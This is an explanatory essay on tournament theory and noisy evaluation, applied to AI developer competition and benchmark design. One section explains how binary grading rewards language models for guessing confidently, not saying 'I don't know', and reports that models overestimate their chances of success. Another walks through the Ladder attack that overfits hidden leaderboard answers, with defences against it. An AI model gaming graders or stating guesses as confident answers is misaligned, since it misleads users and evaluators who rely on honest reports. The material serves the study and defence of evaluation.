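When *r* is 1, this is a lottery in which effort buys tickets. A lower *r* brings the odds closer to even and makes the contest noisier. If one unit of effort costs one unit of prize money, the equilibrium follows from a short calculation. When efforts are equal, raising one's effort by 1% increases the chance of winning by about *r*/4 percentage points. With a prize of V, the extra effort is worth its cost until

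effort = *r*V/4.

For a prize of 100, each competitor spends 25 if *r* is 1 and 12.5 if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 2, the two together spend the full 100. Above 2, they would lose money on average, so this equilibrium no longer exists.

The main difference from the basic Lazear and Rosen model is that the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the efforts, not the absolute gap. A competitor who makes no effort is certain to lose to anyone who makes some, while in the Lazear and Rosen model luck can still bring a win. However, as Drugov and Ryvkin explain, taking logarithms turns a Tullock contest into a Lazear and Rosen tournament whose noise follows a bell-like Gumbel distribution with spread proportional to 1/*r*. If *r* is 1, the formula is also the Bradley–Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, with effort in place of strength.

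### Gambling for first place

A competitor that can choose how variable its output is, as well as its effort, may prefer to make its output more variable. Suppose ten equally good competitors have independent errors from the same bell curve, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one doubles the standard deviation of its errors, its chance rises to about 24%, although its average output stays the same. If all ten do this, each again has a 10% chance, and their effort falls by half.

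When two competitors are equal, taking more risk doesn't change either one's chance of winning, but it can still be attractive because it makes effort less worthwhile. In the example of the two workers with a prize spread of 100 and a σ of 10, one worker might raise σ to 30, with the other seeing this before either chooses an effort. Near ties then become less likely, so both reduce their effort from 2.8 to 1.3. Each still wins half the time and saves about 3.2 in effort costs, while the employer gets less output from both.

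Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that when competitors choose both risk and effort, the only equilibrium has excessive risk and little effort. Hvide proposes giving the highest prize for the most moderate output, which can keep risk low and effort high. That might suit an employer who values steady work, but it wouldn't help an evaluator find the best system.

Competitors who are behind gain the most from risk. Suppose one competitor trails its rival by 10 points on average, and the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of 10 points. The trailing competitor wins about 16% of the time. If that competitor takes more risk and raises the standard deviation to 30, its chance of winning rises to 37%. The leader's chance falls from 84% to 63%, so the leader has a reason to play safe.

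Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) cite four studies to support the claim that mutual funds and investment banks sometimes take excessive risks to get onto year-end lists of top performers.

### Laboratory and field tests

*Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987) reports an early laboratory test of tournament theory. Each participant chose a number to represent effort instead of doing actual work, and higher numbers cost more. Average choices came close to the theory's predictions, but behaviour varied widely between identical tournaments. The theory may therefore predict average effort better than it predicts the behaviour of any particular pair of competitors.

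In another laboratory study, *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) compared ways of paying groups. Pay based on relative performance worked better than pay for reaching a target. Lazear and Rosen's model doesn't predict this, since a suitable target can give the same incentive as competing with a rival. A group's performance also depended on which scheme it had worked under before, which makes a simple ranking of the schemes less reliable.

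Ryvkin and Drugov knew of only one experiment that varied the shape of the noise, by List and colleagues, who used distributions with constant, rising and falling densities. As the number of competitors grew, individual effort changed roughly as predicted, and total effort rose in all three cases. None of the distributions had a heavy tail, so the experiment didn't test the prediction that more competitors can lower total effort.

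Some of the best evidence on professionals competing for real prizes comes from darts. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) analysed 4,776 matches between more than 400 players from 2010 to 2020. Darts is useful to study because players throw separately and, in the first nine darts of a round, try only to score as much as possible. The study measured performance as the average score per three darts over those nine, and ability as the player's average over the previous two years.

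Favourites averaged 102.3 points and underdogs 97.6. The basic model predicts that both players will try less hard when their abilities are more unequal. When the ratio of their abilities was one standard deviation higher, the underdog scored about 0.75 points less, as predicted, but the favourite scored about 0.3 points more. Brox and Goller suggest that strong players may perform worse under the pressure of a close match, or may fear the regret of losing to a much weaker opponent.

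A change in a player's own form could also produce this pattern, because each player's ability is part of the ratio. The ratio rises both when an underdog is in poor form and scores less, and when a favourite is in good form and scores more. Brox and Goller report similar results with other ways of controlling for ability, which makes this explanation less likely. But the study tests Lazear and Rosen's formula only indirectly, because it measures performance rather than effort and varies the gap in ability rather than the noise.

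The study also found that the small advantage of throwing first improved the underdog's performance without lowering the favourite's, so a head start may restore some of the effort lost to an ability gap. Favourites scored less when they expected a stronger opponent in the next round.

### Competition between AI developers

A noisy benchmark gives developers less reason to make real improvements. Suppose two models each have a true score of 70% and take separate tests of 500 tasks. Raising one model's true score by a point increases its chance of ranking first from 50% to about 63%. If the tests have only 50 tasks, the same improvement raises the chance to 54%. If first place is worth the same in both cases, developers have about three times as much incentive to make the improvement when the tests have 500 tasks.

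Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied how developers respond when a rival is ahead. They compared Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) ratings in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The main analysis covers 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new highest-rated model.

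New models tended to improve more over a developer's old model in categories where the old model was further behind the best rival. A 10-point larger gap went with about 4.8 points more improvement (95% interval roughly 2.5 to 7.1), after adjusting for each developer's usual strength in a category and for changes over time in that category.

Rating noise could create this pattern by itself. If noise makes the old model's rating 5 points too low, both the gap and the later improvement look 5 points too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the effect expected from the site's published error estimates. The slope fell only from 0.487 to 0.480, because the gaps varied far more than the noise.

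They also measured the problem by randomly splitting 116,257 contests into two halves and rating the models separately on each. Since the models were the same in both halves, any apparent catching up had to come from noise. The false slope averaged 0.10, much less than 0.48. This check covered only four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories.

The remaining pattern isn't evidence that developers respond to rivals. Raman and colleagues separated the old model's rating from the best rival's and found that a weak old model predicted a larger improvement, but a strong rival did not. A 10-point higher rating for the best rival was associated with a 0.8-point lower rating for the new model, with a standard error of 1.2.

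Two other explanations fit this pattern better. Improvements may be easier in categories where a model is weak, which is why models catch up in Raman and colleagues' theory. The analysis also compares each model with its developer's average over about nine releases. An unusually weak release tends to be followed by a larger improvement because the next one is likely to be closer to average, even if all the ratings are exact. The study doesn't test whether developers invest less when ratings are noisier.

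Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. In Lazear and Rosen's model, closer competitors have more reason to try, provided that coming first still brings a large reward. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of usage, and usage became more evenly spread among developers. The extra reward for finishing first rather than a close second may therefore be small, although OpenRouter covers only part of the market.

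A developer far behind may still prefer a risky project. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model 400 points behind another wins 9% of their contests. A certain gain of 100 points would raise this to 15%, while an even chance of gaining 200 points or nothing would give an average of 17%. The advantage of gambling is small because the developer gets some credit for every contest it wins. The advantage grows if only first place counts. Private testing also lets a developer try several risky versions and discard the failures.

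## What if competitors do not know their own ability and their scores cannot teach them?

The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model know their own ability. Real competitors often have to learn theirs from their results, and noise slows this down. Suppose someone expects their ability at a task to be 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 20. If ability and errors follow bell curves, the best estimate comes from the shrinkage formula used earlier for test scores, with the person's own expectation in place of the group mean. The average of *n* scores gets a weight equal to its reliability ratio, 10²/(10² + 20²/*n*). One score gets a weight of 0.2, so a score of 70 raises the estimate from 50 to 54. The average of 16 scores gets a weight of 0.8, so an average of 70 raises it to 66.

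Better estimates lead to better choices about whether to compete. Suppose people gain from competing if their ability is above 55 and lose if it is below, in proportion to the distance from 55. They should then compete if their estimate is above 55. The table shows the result for a large group who all start from the same expectation.

| Scores each person has seen | Weight | Share who compete | Average ability of those who compete |
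|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 57.2 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 29% | 60.6 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 31% | 61.4 |

Without scores, competitors all make the same choice, whatever their ability. Nobody competes, although 31% would gain from competing. If the threshold were 45, everybody would compete, including the 31% who would lose from it.

### Working hard to influence an employer's beliefs

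Uncertainty about ability can also be a reason to work hard. In Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model, neither the worker nor the employer knows the worker's ability, and later pay depends on what employers come to believe about it. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, build on the one-period version, in which

outcome = ability + effort + luck.

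Employers see only the outcome. They subtract the effort they expect from it, then update their estimate of ability with the same formula. If the formula gives the outcome weight *h* and pay equals estimated ability, one more unit of effort raises pay by *h*. The worker therefore adds effort until its marginal cost equals *h*.

Employers know the worker's incentives and allow for them, so they aren't fooled. The worker would still lose by slacking, because employers would mistake the shortfall for low ability.

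Noise weakens this motive by reducing *h*. If the cost of effort is half its square, effort equals *h*. When ability has a standard deviation of 10, effort is 0.5 if the standard deviation of luck is 10, 0.2 if it is 20 and 0.06 if it is 40. Doubling the noise from 20 to 40 therefore cuts effort by 71%, compared with half in Lazear and Rosen's example. A tournament pays the full prize however weak the evidence that the winner was better, while these employers give less weight to noisier results.

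The motive also weakens as ability becomes known. After 16 scores with a noise of 20, the remaining uncertainty about ability has a standard deviation of only 4.5, and the next score gets a weight of 0.05.

### When noise hides ability

If scores are almost pure noise, career concerns give competitors almost no reason to work. A tournament prize still does, but competitors can't match their effort to their ability. Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, studied this in a version of the Tullock contest where competitors have different costs per unit of effort. Competitors who know nobody's cost, including their own, act as if each cost equalled its expected value.

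Suppose two people compete for a prize of 100 in the lottery form of the contest, and each person's cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5.

| | Neither knows any cost | Both know both costs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total effort | 50 | 58.3 |
| Expected total cost of that effort | 50 | 43.8 |
| Chance that the lower-cost competitor wins, if costs differ | 50% | 75% |

When competitors do not know their own ability, they make less effort in total and find it harder on average, because the one who finds effort easy does no more than the other. Both are also equally likely to be selected. In this example, the figures in the last column stay the same if each competitor knows only how hard they themselves find effort, so they do not need to know this about their rival.

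Wasser proved that expected total effort is never higher when nobody knows any costs than when everyone knows all costs. If everyone has the same expected cost, it is also never higher when nobody knows any costs than when people know only their own. These results don't hold for every kind of contest. Wasser cites work by Morath and Münster on two-player auctions in which the highest effort always wins. There, expected effort is higher when competitors don't know how much they value the prize.

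Noise also limits how well an evaluator can choose among people who decided to compete. If ten people with the abilities in the opening example enter, the top scorer's ability averages 56.9 when each person is scored once and 63.8 when each is scored 16 times.

### When scores can't separate ability from effort

More scores don't help competitors learn their ability if different combinations of ability and effort would produce the same scores. Suppose someone always makes the same effort and their scores average 60. Their ability may be 50, with effort adding 10, or 40, with effort adding 20. This doesn't matter if the next competition takes the same effort, because their average would be 60 either way. But if they could double their effort, their average would rise to 70 in the first case and 80 in the second. They could find out which case they are in by trying different amounts of effort,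 unless noise hides the difference.

A fixed false belief about ability can distort what people learn about effort. In Echenique and Li's extension of Holmström's model, the worker knows the average ability, but the evaluator and the employers are certain of a wrong figure. They can still learn how productive effort is, and the evaluator can raise *h* by paying for a more careful assessment.

A simple case shows how the error spreads. Suppose each unit of effort adds β to the outcome and the cost of effort is half its square. The worker then chooses an effort of *h*β, which adds *h*β² to the average outcome. The others adjust their estimate of β until it explains the outcomes they see:

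believed β² = true β² + (true average ability − believed average ability)/*h*.

Suppose the true β is 4, average ability is 10 and the others believe it is 8. If *h* is 0.5, effort adds 8 and the average outcome is 18. The others attribute 8 of this to ability and 10 to effort, so they believe β is about 4.5. Since the average outcome now matches what they expect, further outcomes will not correct their belief about ability. If noisier assessment lowers *h* to 0.25, they believe β is 4.9. The error is larger because the worker makes less effort, so the others must believe each unit of effort is more productive to make up for the same underestimate of ability.

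Echenique and Li show that the effect of misjudging a worker's ability depends on the direction of the mistake. An evaluator who underestimates ability overestimates the value of effort and so assesses the worker more carefully, which limits the error. One who overestimates ability assesses the worker less carefully, which makes the error worse. Several stable outcomes are then possible, and even a small mistake about ability can lead to a large one about effort.

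Underestimated workers try harder because the evaluator watches them more closely, but they earn less if employers pay only for ability. An employer who hires on estimated ability would also prefer an overestimated worker to an equally able underestimated one. These are theoretical results, though Echenique and Li discuss studies of education and work that fit them.

### Competitors who misjudge themselves

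Competitors may be wrong about their own ability. In *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) studied two players who never revise their beliefs about their own ability. Ability multiplies effort, so an overconfident player thinks each unit of effort produces more than it does. Each player knows the rival's true ability and knows that the rival is mistaken about it. The model excludes cases in which both are underconfident.

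In this model, confidence makes effort seem more productive, which encourages work, but a very confident player also expects to win easily and sees little reason to do more. If the players have the same ability and costs, a player with low or very high confidence therefore works less than the rival, and one with intermediate confidence works more.

Noise affects how overconfident a player must be before they work less than their rival. In the earlier tournament, the prize spread was 100, luck had a standard deviation of 10 and the rival judged their own ability correctly. A player who overestimates the product of their effort by 50% chooses an effort of 4.1, compared with the rival's 2.8, and wins 54% of the time. The extra wins don't quite make up for the extra effort. By Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's equations, this player would work less than the rival only if they overestimated themselves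 more than 12-fold. If the standard deviation were 5, that threshold would fall to 2.8-fold, because luck would be less likely to overturn what the player sees as a comfortable lead.

Misplaced confidence can also change who wins. When neither player has it and both have the same costs, the abler one works harder and wins more often, but a less able player with the right amount of overconfidence can overtake the abler one. The result depends on what the players are mistaken about. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite a model by Ludwig and colleagues in which overconfident players underestimate the cost of effort and always work harder than an otherwise equal rival.

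Fixed overconfidence can also keep people from giving up. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models entrepreneurs who search for better ideas and can always return to their best one so far. Their projects have no tendency to improve, but each entrepreneur believes that their own does. They quit when the current project falls too far below their best result.

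Suppose overconfident searchers imagine an improvement per unit of time worth half of what searching costs. Without the model's reward for rank, they tolerate a setback 39% larger than a realistic searcher would before quitting. Their best idea is 39% better on average, but they search for 92% longer, so they end up with about 15% less after costs. Howes and colleagues show that overconfidence improves the whole distribution of discoveries and makes it more unequal. Their model is about when to quit, and assumes everyone has already entered.

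### Feedback during a tournament

Competitors can't learn from past scores if they keep no record of them. They start every round with their original expectations, even if the evaluator has a full record and can choose well. *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (Ederer, 2010) compares competitors in this position with others who receive feedback. Two workers compete over two periods, and the one with the higher total output wins. Nobody knows either worker's ability at the start. After the first period, the manager either reveals the gap in their output or reveals nothing.

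If ability adds to output, what workers learn about their ability doesn't change the value of effort, but the gap between their scores at half-time does. Suppose two equally able workers compete with a prize spread of 100, and luck has a standard deviation of 10 in each period. Without feedback, each chooses an effort of 2.0 in both periods. With feedback, a gap at half-time lowers second-period effort just as an equal gap in ability did in the one-period tournament, from 2.8 after a tie to 1.0 after a gap of 20. Averaged over the possible gaps, second-period effort is still 2.0.

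Ederer proved that average effort is the same with and without feedback whenever the cost of effort rises with its square, even if abilities differ. Feedback lowers average second-period effort if the marginal cost of effort rises at an increasing rate, and raises it if the marginal cost rises at a decreasing rate.

Feedback matters more if ability multiplies effort, because workers who learn that their ability is high have a reason to work harder. Suppose one worker's ability is 1.5 and the other's is 0.5. If each makes an effort of 1, they produce 2 in total. If the abler worker makes an effort of 1.5 and the other 0.5, they produce 2.5 with the same total effort. Workers who expect feedback also try harder in the first period, because a rival who falls behind may conclude that their own ability is low.

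With evenly spread noise, these effects mean that feedback raises total output. With noise that follows a bell curve, a large gap also discourages both workers, and either giving or withholding feedback can produce more output. In Ederer's numerical examples, which hold total uncertainty constant, feedback raised output when ability had a variance of 1 and lowered it when the variance was 0.5. When results contain little information about ability, feedback can still discourage workers by revealing a large gap, without helping them match their effort to their ability.

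In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) tested feedback in a simpler setting with no noise and no unknown ability. Two players bid in two stages, the higher total bid wins the prize, and both pay what they bid. Feedback after the first stage is about the rival's bid. In theory, the two players' bids should add up to the value of the prize on average, whatever the feedback.

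In the experiment, 180 students played 20 games each under four policies, which revealed the exact bid, whether it reached 5, whether it reached 10, or only who was ahead. Total bids exceeded the prize of 20 by 7.0 to 8.7%, depending on the policy, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for each figure extends about 4 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points. Players who had already spent more were less likely to stop bidding, although money already spent shouldn't affect that choice. Players had no unknown ability to learn about, so the experiment doesn't test Ederer's results on learning.

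### Do language models know what they can do?

A language model is normally like a competitor without a record. Its parameters don't change between tasks unless developers train it further, so it can use its past results only if someone includes them in the text it reads. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models with and without their past results in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

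They first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident on average. Most gave somewhat higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing the two, although Claude models did improve with capability.

The next experiment offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Models could still see earlier contracts and their results. The experiment used 512 such sequences.

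Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned about nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, since their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones hardly changed. Accepting half the contracts at random would still have earned nothing, so these models must have used information they already had to decide which to decline.

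All the models still predicted success more than half the time at the ninth contract, but this doesn't prove that they failed to learn. A forecaster who starts by predicting an 80% chance of success, and is as sure of this as if they had seen ten earlier results, should still predict 67% after four successes and four failures.

The models' choices were close to the best ones given their own forecasts, so poor forecasts caused most of the bad decisions. The experiment gives direct evidence about the choice to compete, but it didn't measure effort, so it doesn't show whether the models respond to uncertainty about their ability as workers do in Holmström's or Ederer's theories.

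Barkan and colleagues also didn't vary the accuracy of the feedback, so its effect has to be estimated from theory. With the grader from the earlier example, which accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a model that solves half its tasks would pass 45% of the time. It would slightly underestimate itself if it treated that pass rate as its success rate. If it corrected for the grader's error rates, it would need about twice as many results to estimate its success rate as precisely as it could with error-free grades.

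On longer tasks, experience sometimes made forecasts worse. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every step of 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. Current systems may forecast better, since the newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first two experiments were run with such reasoning switched off.

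Past results may not predict success on a different task, even one about the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that performance varied greatly between tasks built from the same dataset, and that models' ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable predictors of success.

A model may contain better information about its chances of success than its stated forecasts reveal. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activity, to predict success on mathematics and programming tasks before the model had written anything. But fitting a probe requires graded attempts, so the information is extracted by an outsider who has a record of the model's results.

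An outsider may also make better use of a written record. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour, though not their success at tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when a model saw only a general description, and 0.19 when it also saw its own measured history. When Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the model's behaviour from the same history, the correlation was 0.28. Models did no better with their own history than with another model's, so the benefit came from the record rather than from special self-knowledge.

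### Grading that rewards guessing

Grading can also reward a model for guessing instead of answering "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is always the best choice. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64, but also gives 36 wrong answers.

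Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the confidence threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the guessing model scores 28 and the candid one still scores 60.

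The paper proves that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, and argues that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. It includes no experiment that trains models under the two scoring rules to measure how much of the problem such grading causes.

Grading errors would complicate the remedy. With the same grader as before, an answer with a chance *p* of being right passes with probability 0.1 + 0.7*p*. If the target is 90%, an answer marked wrong loses 9 points. Even an answer that is certainly right earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the best policy is never to answer. At a target of 50%, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 57%.

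The same errors would distort stated probabilities. A model trained to predict its grades would learn to give 80% to answers that are certainly right and 10% to answers that are certainly wrong. Rad and colleagues showed that random errors at these rates don't change which answers earn more on average. But the errors change the level of confidence that training rewards, and longer training wouldn't correct this. These effects follow from the arithmetic, and neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kalai and colleagues tested them. A developer who knew the grader's error rates could allow for them. To make answering worthwhile above a 90% chance of being right, the developer would set the penalty for a failed answer at 2.7 points instead of 9.

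## Can an evaluator gain by adding noise on purpose?

Evaluators usually try to remove noise, but adding some uncertainty on purpose can help them. It can keep developers from training only for the tasks they expect, protect a test set that people use many times, or make a contest less decisive. Each use reduces accuracy, and each stops working under conditions that are common in AI evaluation.

### Keeping the tasks secret

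A benchmark covers only part of what users need, and developers who know its tasks have little reason to work on anything else. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer.

1. The evaluator announces how it will draw tasks and score them, but not which tasks it has.
2. The developer decides what model to build.
3. The evaluator draws its tasks at random, tests the model and publishes the score.

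The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants the model to do well on everything users need. In the simplest version, the evaluator tests the model on a single task from its private collection of tasks. The developer then does best by maximising the expected score, given its beliefs about what the collection may contain. If those beliefs match users' needs, the developer builds the model that serves users best.

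Suppose users need coding, mathematics and translation equally, but the evaluator can test only coding and mathematics. If it publishes its tasks, the developer has no reason to improve translation. If it keeps them secret and the developer thinks all three are equally likely to come up, the developer works on all three.

The benefit comes from secrecy rather than from the random draw. A developer who knew that the collection held only coding and mathematics would maximise the average of those two, whether the evaluator tested both or picked one at random. The method therefore fails if the developer works out what the evaluator can test, or guesses wrongly from the start. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to users is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs and users' needs. *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and the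 distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the beliefs and the needs assign to any group of tasks. At a distance of 0.05, the loss is at most a fifth of *B*. Above 0.25, the bound is uninformative because the loss can't exceed *B* anyway.

Testing on few tasks also makes the score noisy. If a model's scores on 90 tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 points when the evaluator draws one task at random and 3.4 points when it draws 25. But the developer learns what the evaluator tests faster from larger samples. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks, and the developer starts with correct beliefs, held as firmly as if they rested on 400 observations. After the developer has seen *m* tasks, the bound on the loss is 4*Bm*/(*m* + 400), which passes *B* when *m* reaches about 133. The guarantee lasts 33 rounds if the evaluator reveals four tasks per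 round, but only four rounds if it reveals 32.

An evaluator can counter this by finding and filling gaps in its collection. In the model, this eventually reduces the loss, but real evaluators may be too slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

Their experiment simulated a developer with a fixed capacity to divide between eight underlying skills, which they estimated from the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions. The evaluator could test only 90 of 400 tasks, which used four of the skills. When the developer knew about nearly all the skills and had enough tasks to learn from, secret testing led to a model close to the best possible one for users, but publishing the tasks did not, however many the evaluator published. The simulated developer trained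 for every task it knew about, so the result doesn't show that real developers would respond to secrecy in this way.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a whole market, with language models as some of the participants. Private test sets narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

### Hiding how performance measures count

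An employer can also withhold from workers how much each measure of their performance will count toward their rewards. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 model of this by Ederer, Holden and Meyer.

An example shows why adding noise can help. A worker divides ten hours between two jobs, and the employer pays 10 for each hour spent on whichever job a coin toss selects. Spending all ten hours on one job earns either 100 or nothing, while an even split earns 50 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will split the time, unless they are much better at one of the jobs. A worker who cares only about average pay would put all ten hours into the job they do even slightly better.

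Repetition weakens the incentive. If the employer tosses the coin again on each of 250 working days, a worker who always does the same job has average daily pay of about 50, with a standard deviation of only about 3. The worker then faces very little risk and has little reason to do both jobs. A developer with many models on many leaderboards is in a similar position.

None of this implies that random grading errors make training broader. When a training program draws tasks at random and grades them correctly, the average reward still reflects performance on the whole collection. Random grading errors weaken the push towards correct answers on those tasks and do not reward learning anything outside them.

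### Protecting a test set from repeated use

Developers who check many versions against the same held-out tasks gradually fit their systems to those tasks, much as self-improvement loops fit to a reused selection set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces this overfitting without any knowledge of the subject. It works on competition sites such as Kaggle, which score entries against hidden answers.

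If every answer is yes or no, the attacker can submit many lists of random guesses, keep the lists that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept list has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, after 1,000 submissions against 4,000 hidden answers, the majority vote would score about 61%, though the attacker would still get only 50% on new questions.

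Adding noise to every score is a weak defence, because the attacker can submit the same list 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a method that combines noise with a limit on how much the test set reveals.

1. The developer submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
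2. The program checks whether the two figures differ by more than a threshold, such as 1 point, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If they don't, it reports the training accuracy. The developer already knew this figure, and learns only that the held-out one is close to it.
4. If they do, it reports the held-out accuracy with noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

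The noise limits how much any single held-out example can affect the answers, so the developer can't fit a model to individual examples. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the models overfit.

The formal guarantee requires a very large held-out set. With the constants in the proof, it takes about 69 million examples to answer 1,000 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Smaller sets may work in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a benchmark of 500 tasks will. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a different error bound for Thresholdout. With a threshold of 1 point and 95% confidence, that bound is never below about 4.5 points, however large the held-out set.

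The Ladder protects the test set without random numbers. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. Random guesses rarely set a new record, so the attacker learns little. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack against 4,000 hidden answers, it produced a large false gain under Kaggle's ordinary scoring. Under the Ladder, the gain was no more than the best single list of guesses would get by luck, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 submissions.

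They also designed a version that sets its own margin, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry's score and the old one's. On 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as ordinary scoring. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows the rule did little harm but can't show whether it reduces overfitting.

The Ladder's drawback is that it hides small improvements. If two versions of a system get different results on 10% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 points. The median rise in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was 0.8 points, so a rule that hides rises smaller than one standard error might have hidden more than half of them.

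An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running the rule once for each rank instead of once for each entrant, which doesn't rely on each person having only one account. Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder stops developers from specialising in the kind of task the benchmark contains, because specialising also raises their score on new tasks of the same kind.

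### Making a contest less decisive

More noise usually lowers effort in the standard tournament, but a contest can also have too little noise. In the table's example, two equal competitors want a prize of 100, and the cost of effort is half the square of the effort. The example is a Tullock contest, in which the chance of winning depends on each competitor's cost of effort, and a higher *r* means less noise.

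| Contest | Average effort of each competitor | Average cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| *r* = 1 | 7.1 | 25 |
| *r* = 2 | 10.0 | 50 |
| No noise | 9.4 | 50 |

Without noise, whoever tries harder always wins. Neither competitor can settle on a fixed effort, because the other would do slightly more, so both have to vary their effort unpredictably. Each increase in effort is more burdensome than the last, so competitors who vary their effort do less on average than they would at a steady level with the same average burden. Adding some noise makes a steady effort possible.

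Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Optimal contest design*, looked for the contest that gives an organiser the most total effort after subtracting the prize money. When competitors are equally able and don't seek risk, the best contest gives equal prizes to all but one of them. It must be precise enough to make slacking costly, but not so precise that competitors gain by slightly outdoing each other. In its Tullock form, the best *r* for *n* competitors is

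(*n* − 1)/(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*),

which is 2 for two competitors, 4.7 for ten and 23.6 for a hundred. Larger contests therefore need less noise.

The organiser can get the same result by treating all results above a cap as equal. Moderate measurement error does not prevent this. In the example with two competitors, a cap still produces an effort of 10 from each if errors are spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. If measurement is much noisier, the organiser may have to accept less effort, and adding noise would make things worse.

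AI benchmarks are probably not too decisive, since a model that is one point better than its rival often scores lower, even on tests of 500 tasks. A cap would also defeat the purpose of a test meant to find the best system, because it ignores differences among the strongest entrants.

### Making manipulation less worthwhile

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies people who can change how they look to an evaluator without becoming better qualified, for example by cramming for an entrance test. In its simplest example, half the applicants are qualified and have high scores, and the other half are unqualified and have low scores. An unqualified applicant can get a high score, but the effort offsets half the value of being accepted.

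If the evaluator accepts everyone with a high score, all the unqualified applicants cram and get in, so only 50% of decisions are correct. If the evaluator instead accepts every high score and half of the low ones, cramming raises an applicant's chance of getting in from 50% to 100%. That gain doesn't outweigh the effort, so nobody crams. Half of the unqualified applicants still get in, but 75% of decisions are now correct.

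The evaluator will be tempted to break this promise. Once nobody has crammed, it could avoid all mistakes by accepting only applicants with high scores, but applicants who expected this would cram. Braverman and Garg prove that the same temptation arises whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. If there are many evaluators, each has even less reason to keep its promise, because its own rule has little effect on how applicants behave.

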